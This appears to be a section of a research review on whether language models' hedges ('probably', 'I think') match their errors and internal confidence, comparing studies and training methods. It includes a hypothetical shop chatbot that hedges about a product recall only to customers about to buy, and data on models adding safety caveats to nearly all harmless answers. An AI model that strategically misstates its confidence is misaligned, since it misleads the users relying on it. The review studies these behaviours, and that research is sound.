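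Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that four models repeated in all 15 extra answers. A method based on repeated answers had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 for telling these errors from correct answers. That was almost inevitable, since the researchers had selected errors that didn't vary. But classifiers that used the models' internal activity reached between 0.75 and 0.86 when trained and tested on the same collection of questions. So the models may contain signs of doubt that repeated answers don't reveal. However, the researchers trained the classifiers on right and wrong answers, not on doubt, so the classifiers may instead have learned which kinds of question the models tend to get wrong.

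Different measures of a model's internal confidence can also give different results for the same text. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared three of them on the reasoning that models write out before answering. On one set of expert questions, QwQ-32B's wording expressed an average confidence of 0.55. Its internal confidence was 0.82 by a method that uses the model's internal activity, 0.70 by repeated sampling and 0.61 by the probabilities of its words. The model seems much too cautious by the first method and only slightly too cautious by the last.

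The last figure also depends on an arbitrary choice. The method produces a number with no fixed upper limit, which the researchers divided by 8 and capped at 1. If they had divided by 10, 0.61 would have become about 0.49 (assuming the cap had little effect), and the same wording would have looked slightly overconfident.

Asking a model for its confidence isn't a reliable check, because its answers can contradict each other and can depend on who seems to be making the claim. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be correct, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when they presented it as the user's.

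The measure must also be independent of the wording it is supposed to test. *MetaFaith* reports leaving other measures of uncertainty out of its main experiments because they had matched the wording poorly in preliminary tests. But if the wording was unfaithful, a good measure should have matched it poorly. Choosing the measure that agrees best with the wording can make models look more faithful than they are.

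Measurement is still possible despite these problems. If a model gives the same answer every time, even when the format and the order of the options change, and its internal activity also indicates high confidence, then "I have no idea" clearly doesn't match its confidence. A gap of 0.1 between stated and measured confidence, found by only one method, is not enough to establish a clear mismatch.

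### Is a mismatch dishonest?

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends someone else to accept as true. A mismatch between a model's expressed and internal confidence doesn't show that intent. Gani and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3.1 with one trained on examples of another model's reasoning. On a set of graduate-level questions, the version trained on those examples expressed less confidence (0.46, compared with 0.80), but its internal confidence was slightly higher (0.89 compared with 0.84 by one method, and 0.79 compared with 0.74 by another). The examples probably taught it to write hesitantly. It sounds less sure than it is, but it has no apparent reason to mislead anyone.

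A model can accidentally fall short of Anthropic's standard for conveying confidence, so an evaluator could argue that intent doesn't matter. The standard is a reasonable goal for a developer, but "unfaithful" describes such a failure better than "dishonest", which suggests a motive the evaluator hasn't shown.

The model might also use hedges consistently, but on its own scale. If it says "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9, readers who don't know this will misunderstand it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this explanation in 13 models. The researchers calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge on one set of questions, then used those averages to predict its confidence when it used the same hedges again. On new questions from the same collection, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average,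 depending on the model. On other collections, they were off by 0.12 to 0.29. A private scale explains some mismatches, but it often changes with the task.

What counts as an honest answer also depends on the question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that someone who is unsure of a fact can take a question about it in several ways, such as a request for their best guess or for how likely they consider each possibility. A model that is 60% confident in Vienna can honestly give "Vienna" as its best guess. Yona and colleagues' basic prompt asked for a full answer in at most one sentence and didn't mention uncertainty. An unhedged answer to that prompt is weak evidence of dishonesty, but it is stronger evidence when the prompt asks the model to hedge if unsure, as some of their other prompts did.

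A match between wording and confidence doesn't prove honesty either. Keeling and Street quote earlier researchers who warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* raises a similar concern about faithfulness, since a model could learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Models are often less sure about obscure subjects, so this rule would produce a good score even if the hedges didn't depend on the model's confidence. An evaluator could test for the rule with obscure facts the model is confident about and famous ones it is unsure about. If the model hedges on the obscure facts and not on the famous ones, the good score came from the rule.

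The best evidence of dishonesty would be a mismatch that appears only when the model has a reason to mislead. Suppose the shop's chatbot confirms the recall in every neutral conversation and when a customer asks how to return the heater, but says "may have been recalled" to customers who are about to buy one. A hesitant style or a private scale would affect all these conversations alike.

The evaluator would still have to check that the sales conversation didn't give the chatbot a genuine reason for doubt. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because these might change what the model believes. If a customer mentions hearing that the recall was a mistake, the chatbot could be sincere in saying "may".

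## Whether current models' hedges track their errors and confidence

Most people don't ask a chatbot to express uncertainty, so the hedges they see are ones the model adds unprompted. In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues tested whether such hedges signal errors to users. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and asked only for accurate and concise answers.

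Each question had a complete version and a version that left out a key detail but had the same correct answer. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

The models gave 1,169 answers and otherwise declined or asked for the missing detail. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
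| Hedged | 128 | 72 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. But a user who checked only the hedged answers would miss 390 of the 518 errors.

AUROC measures how well the hedges separate wrong answers from right ones. If we pair every wrong answer with every right one, only the wrong answer is hedged in 22% of pairs, and only the right answer is hedged in 8%. The other 70% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, probably because they had a separate level for emphatic answers such as "definitely". The score is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing mainly because the models hedged so rarely.

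Two of the researchers coded the answers by hand, which avoids the errors of a word list. But they defined hedges narrowly, counting "I think" and "might" while putting "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Medlock and Briscoe had thought "likely" such a good hedge cue that they started their program with it. Under the newer definition, "It was likely Vienna" is an unhedged answer, so the 75.3% of wrong answers without a hedge may include some that expressed doubt.

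When the two researchers first scored the answers for hedging, their kappa was only 0.498. They reread their definitions, scored the answers again and reached a kappa of 1.0 on 359 answers. The second kappa is weaker evidence than it looks, because both researchers knew that their agreement had been low the first time.

They also agreed closely on which answers were correct (kappa 0.853), but both had mistakenly marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. They later found this mistake with the help of an AI model and changed 247 labels.

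The models got 57% of specialist questions wrong and 34% of general ones, but the main hedging figures combine the two. The results also don't show whether the models doubted their wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues planned to measure this by repeating the questions, but didn't. Some of the 390 unhedged errors may have been sincere.

### A specialist test that found no relationship

*MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about MRI scanners. With multiple-choice options, all four answered more than 93% correctly. Without the options, Llama got 37% right and the other three got about 60%. Roughly 2,500 of those 5,460 answers were wrong, and hedging identified them no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model.

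This result is hard to interpret because Radau doesn't describe how he detected hedges or report how often they occurred. If a detector only records whether an answer contains a hedge, the formula is:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

A model that hedges 2% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones has an AUROC of 0.51, although every answer it hedges is wrong. A model that hedges half of both kinds has an AUROC of 0.50. The scores are nearly equal, even though the first model hedges too rarely and the second hedges right and wrong answers equally often. Evaluators should therefore publish the hedging rates for right and wrong answers along with the AUROC.

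Another AI model marked the answers, and its errors may have hidden a weak relationship. It agreed with a person on 122 of 136 answers, and nearly all of its errors were right answers that it marked wrong. Such errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but there were probably too few to hide a strong relationship.

Radau also uses "hedge" for noncommittal answers given because the question didn't specify a scanner. Naming the scanner reduced these from 1.7% to 0.07% of the questions concerned. The original answers were reasonable, since the correct setting can depend on the manufacturer. An evaluator who counted them as failures would penalise a model for not committing to an answer when the question was incomplete.

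### Declining to answer is a separate behaviour

An unsure model can also decline to answer or ask for more information. The models in the study by Sadi and colleagues did this for 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer those questions, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

The wording gave little sign that these answers were guesses. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers. "Assuming you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" would help the user more than "I think he was an Apache", because it gives the reason for the doubt. But it contains no typical hedge cue, so a list of hedge words would probably miss it.

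The five models also differed much more in how often they hedged wrong answers than in how often they declined to answer. They declined between 32% and 36% of the incomplete questions, so an evaluator who measured only that would have considered them almost identical. But the share of wrong answers they hedged ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B.

Tests may encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points on average, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model should decline. Adding "I think" doesn't change the score under either rule. A model can therefore learn from a test when to decline without learning how to word its answers. To reward wording as well, the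 test needs a score that depends on expressed confidence, such as the Brier score.

### Too much caution and too little

Chatbots often add caveats to safety advice, so it may seem odd that models hedge too little. In the same study, models added a safety caveat to 91% of their answers to 50 harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The share rose to 99% when the question began with "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even though some of the questions were about ladders or grease fires.

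Safety caveats are usually advice, so a model can add them often while rarely admitting doubt about facts. These models added caveats to nearly all the safety answers but hedged only a quarter of the factual errors. A single hedging rate that covered both would make them look moderately cautious.

Only 36% of the hedged answers were right, so the 72 right ones aren't necessarily examples of over-hedging. If readers take "I think" to mean about a 60% chance, the hedged answers sounded too confident as a group. Some of the hedges may have been unnecessary, but the study can't show which ones without an estimate of the model's confidence.

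Sometimes an overconfident answer needs a condition rather than an expression of doubt such as "probably". The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several chatbots described rules from one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. Adding "in England" might fix such an answer. Full Fact's "transparency" score combines expressing uncertainty with citing good sources and separating fact from opinion, so it can't show how well a chatbot hedges.

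### Hedges compared with the model's own confidence

An unhedged error may be an honest mistake, so researchers also compare a model's wording with its confidence. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten collections of questions, using Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score, on which a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. When the prompts didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers sounded almost completely certain even when the model answered the same question differently each time.

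Asking the models to hedge helped only a little, raising the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each collection. The researchers also found no statistically significant correlation between average wording scores and average confidence across the collections for 14 of the 16 models. Some of the mismatch may come from the judge model that scored the wording, since its scores matched human ratings only moderately well.

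### Whether a model's "probably" has a stable meaning

A model may attach its own confidence levels to hedges, and these levels often change with the task. To measure them, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* defines "marker internal confidence" as the model's average confidence when it uses a particular hedge. If a model says "probably" in four answers, with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the marker internal confidence of "probably" is 0.7.

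In tests on 11 collections of questions, GPT-5's averages predicted its confidence in new answers with an average error of 0.11 when the answers came from the same collection and 0.26 when they came from a different one.

One reason is that what a cue means depends on how hard the questions are. For seven of the 13 models tested, the correlation between a cue's average confidence and the model's accuracy on the collection of questions was above 0.6. So "probably" tends to signal higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones. A user who learned what "probably" means in a model's answers about geography could misjudge the same model's answers about medicine.

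A small prediction error can also mean that the cues barely differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of the 13 models, at 0.08 within a collection and 0.12 across collections. But the average confidence for each cue varied little, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. If "possibly" and "very likely" both stand for a confidence of about 0.8, either one will predict the model's confidence well, but the user would learn almost nothing from which one the model used.

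The researchers also checked whether models rank their cues in the same order on different collections. They counted the absence of a hedge as a cue, which made the rankings look more consistent than they were. The table shows the average rank correlation with and without that cue for the five models in the paper's main comparison. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same every time.

| Model | Unhedged sentences included | Hedge cues only |
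|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Suppose, for example, that a model's unhedged sentences always have the highest confidence. On one collection, "likely", "probably" and "possibly" rank next, in that order, and on another they rank in reverse. The rank correlation between the two collections is −1 for the three hedges, the lowest possible value, but including the unhedged sentences raises it to 0.2.

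For four of these five models, whether a sentence has a hedge is a more consistent sign of confidence than which hedge it has. The exception is the smallest model, so greater capability doesn't seem to guarantee a more consistent vocabulary. Correlations based on only a few cues are unstable, and the exact figures may change with more data.

The researchers labelled each sentence separately and used several kinds of question, which avoids two weaknesses of the older studies. However, they told the models to hedge briefly when unsure, and the cues that models add without that instruction may be more or less consistent.

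### Choosing a word for a known probability

A model can word its hedges poorly even when it estimates its own confidence well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability, such as the chance of a flood, and had them choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second task asked them to describe how uncertain the prediction was.

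The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but each model's choices for different numbers often contradicted each other. A model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". Giving the models the exact probability, so that they didn't have to estimate it, made their choices depend less on the subject matter but didn't eliminate the contradictions. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is in putting probabilities into words.

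The results were much worse for the second task, but this may be partly due to the test. Even the least precise predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and the most precise had less than 2. A person could reasonably call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalises a model for leaving some of the phrases unused. The result for probability is more convincing because that task covered values from 5% to 95%.

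### Prompts about self-knowledge

*MetaFaith* tried to improve hedging with prompts about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most successful prompts told a model that it was very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On trivia questions, this raised GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. People preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers from a prompt that simply asked for hedges.

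The examples of hedges account for much of the gain. With the examples but no mention of metacognition, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.68 and 0.69, about two thirds of the way to 0.75.

None of these scores proves that the model put its hedges in the right places, since a model that always answers "possibly" can also score 0.75. The prompts may simply have made the models hedge more.

A later test supports this suspicion. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* applied a prompt of this kind to four models, and the differences in confidence between their cues shrank. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The prompt made the model's choice of hedge less informative, although earlier work had found that such prompts improve faithfulness scores.

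### Training models to hedge faithfully

Eikema and colleagues trained models on their own answers, a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model each of 5,654 trivia questions ten times.
2. Estimate its confidence in each answer from how often the other nine contradict it.
3. Add a hedge that matches this confidence, such as "quite likely" for 0.75.
4. Train the model on the hedged answers.

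The method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. It raised the faithfulness of OLMo 2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78 on similar trivia questions, while a prompt that asked for hedges reached 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other collections, but these were also short factual questions. Its accuracy was up to 3.3 percentage points lower than the original model's.

Some of the new wording would puzzle users. "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" is a strange reply to someone who asked who directed it. The trained model called 54% of its answers to the trivia questions "impossible" or "almost impossible". Low confidence was reasonable, since it got only about 22% of the questions right.

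The error analysis also measures over-hedging, which is rarely measured. The original model usually stated its answers flatly, so its faithfulness score on a question was about equal to its confidence. Suppose both were 0.9. If training doesn't change the confidence, the new model can score lower only by sounding less than 0.8 confident, because even complete certainty is only 0.1 too high.

On these assumptions, the trained model over-hedged on all 94 of the 932 questions where it did worse, or about 10%. Eikema and colleagues found that the largest drops occurred when the model was very confident. They call this "underhedging", although the problem was too much doubt.

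### Rewarding a model for judging itself

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a method that trains a model on numbers first and adds the words later. The model gives each sentence a confidence score, and training rewards scores that match the agreement among its repeated answers. The model also predicts how well its scores will match. For answers that match better than average, the method multiplies this part of the training signal by:

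2 − (predicted match − actual match)²

A perfect prediction doubles the signal. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the scores.

The table gives average results over ten collections of questions. Faithfulness here is the revised score that covers only the model's range of confidence.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
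|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| New method, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| New method, hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 on the same test, even with MetaFaith prompts. The researchers trained their models on only 2,000 trivia questions, yet faithfulness also improved on mathematics and science. Moving from trivia to those subjects is a much harder test than the one used for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. That method did much worse when the subject changed, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points.

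The new method's results are also harder to explain by constant hedging. On trivia questions, the researchers compared the model's expressed confidence with its internal confidence and found that the method worked about equally well at every confidence level. A model that used the same hedge for every answer would do badly at the highest and lowest levels.

It is less clear that self-prediction caused the improvement. A model whose prediction is off by 0.4 still gets a multiplier of 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. So the multiplier gives more weight to faithful answers almost regardless of how well the model judges itself, and the comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of that extra weight from the effect of self-prediction.

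The largest models trained this way have 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results show that a small model can learn to report faithful numbers, but not that it can choose the right words, because another model writes the hedges. Separating the two tasks makes sense if models are bad at choosing words for known probabilities.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Faithful hedges don't warn users about errors that a model makes with confidence. Developers could instead adjust hedges according to which answers are correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a system that does this after a model has answered. It estimates how confident the answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past results, and has a language model rewrite the answer with a hedge that matches the corrected estimate. The researchers report that calibration improved by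 up to 58% on familiar kinds of question. They also report gains of up to 66% in "faithfulness", by which they mean how well hedges match the truth rather than the model's confidence.

A correction based only on the original wording can't separate right from wrong answers any better than the wording did. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 60% of the unhedged answers and 36% of the hedged ones were right. From wording alone, the system would learn to add something like "probably" to every unhedged answer. The answers would then be well calibrated, but the 390 unhedged errors would still express the same confidence as the 579 unhedged right answers. The system can also use other information, such as agreement among repeated answers, and it needs such information to do better.

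Another approach is to teach a model to predict its own errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small models to estimate how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right before answering it. On topics that weren't in the training data, these estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Before training, when the models stated their confidence as a number, the correlation was 0.04. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the estimates after training came directly from the models' internal activity.

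Yax and colleagues then examined what the models had learned. They compared the estimates with accuracy, meaning the probability a model gives to the correct option, and with consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on this question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

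On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's estimates (Qwen3.5-9B) had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical topics it hadn't trained on, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It gave high estimates for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option.

On unfamiliar subjects, training a model to predict whether it would be right mostly taught it to report how consistent its answers were. Faithfulness scores use something close to this consistency as their measure of internal confidence, so hedges based on the model's predictions could be faithful but would miss confident errors on those subjects. Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

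*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a related limit in models that interpret images. The researchers trained models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on new kinds of tasks. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on a less accurate model's results instead of its own, it underestimated its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

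But the models didn't learn which kinds of task were hard for them. When the researchers tested this with pairs of task types, the models were right in only 39% to 63% of cases, about as often as by guessing. Such a model could choose a hedge that suits its average accuracy, but it couldn't identify the tasks that need a stronger one.
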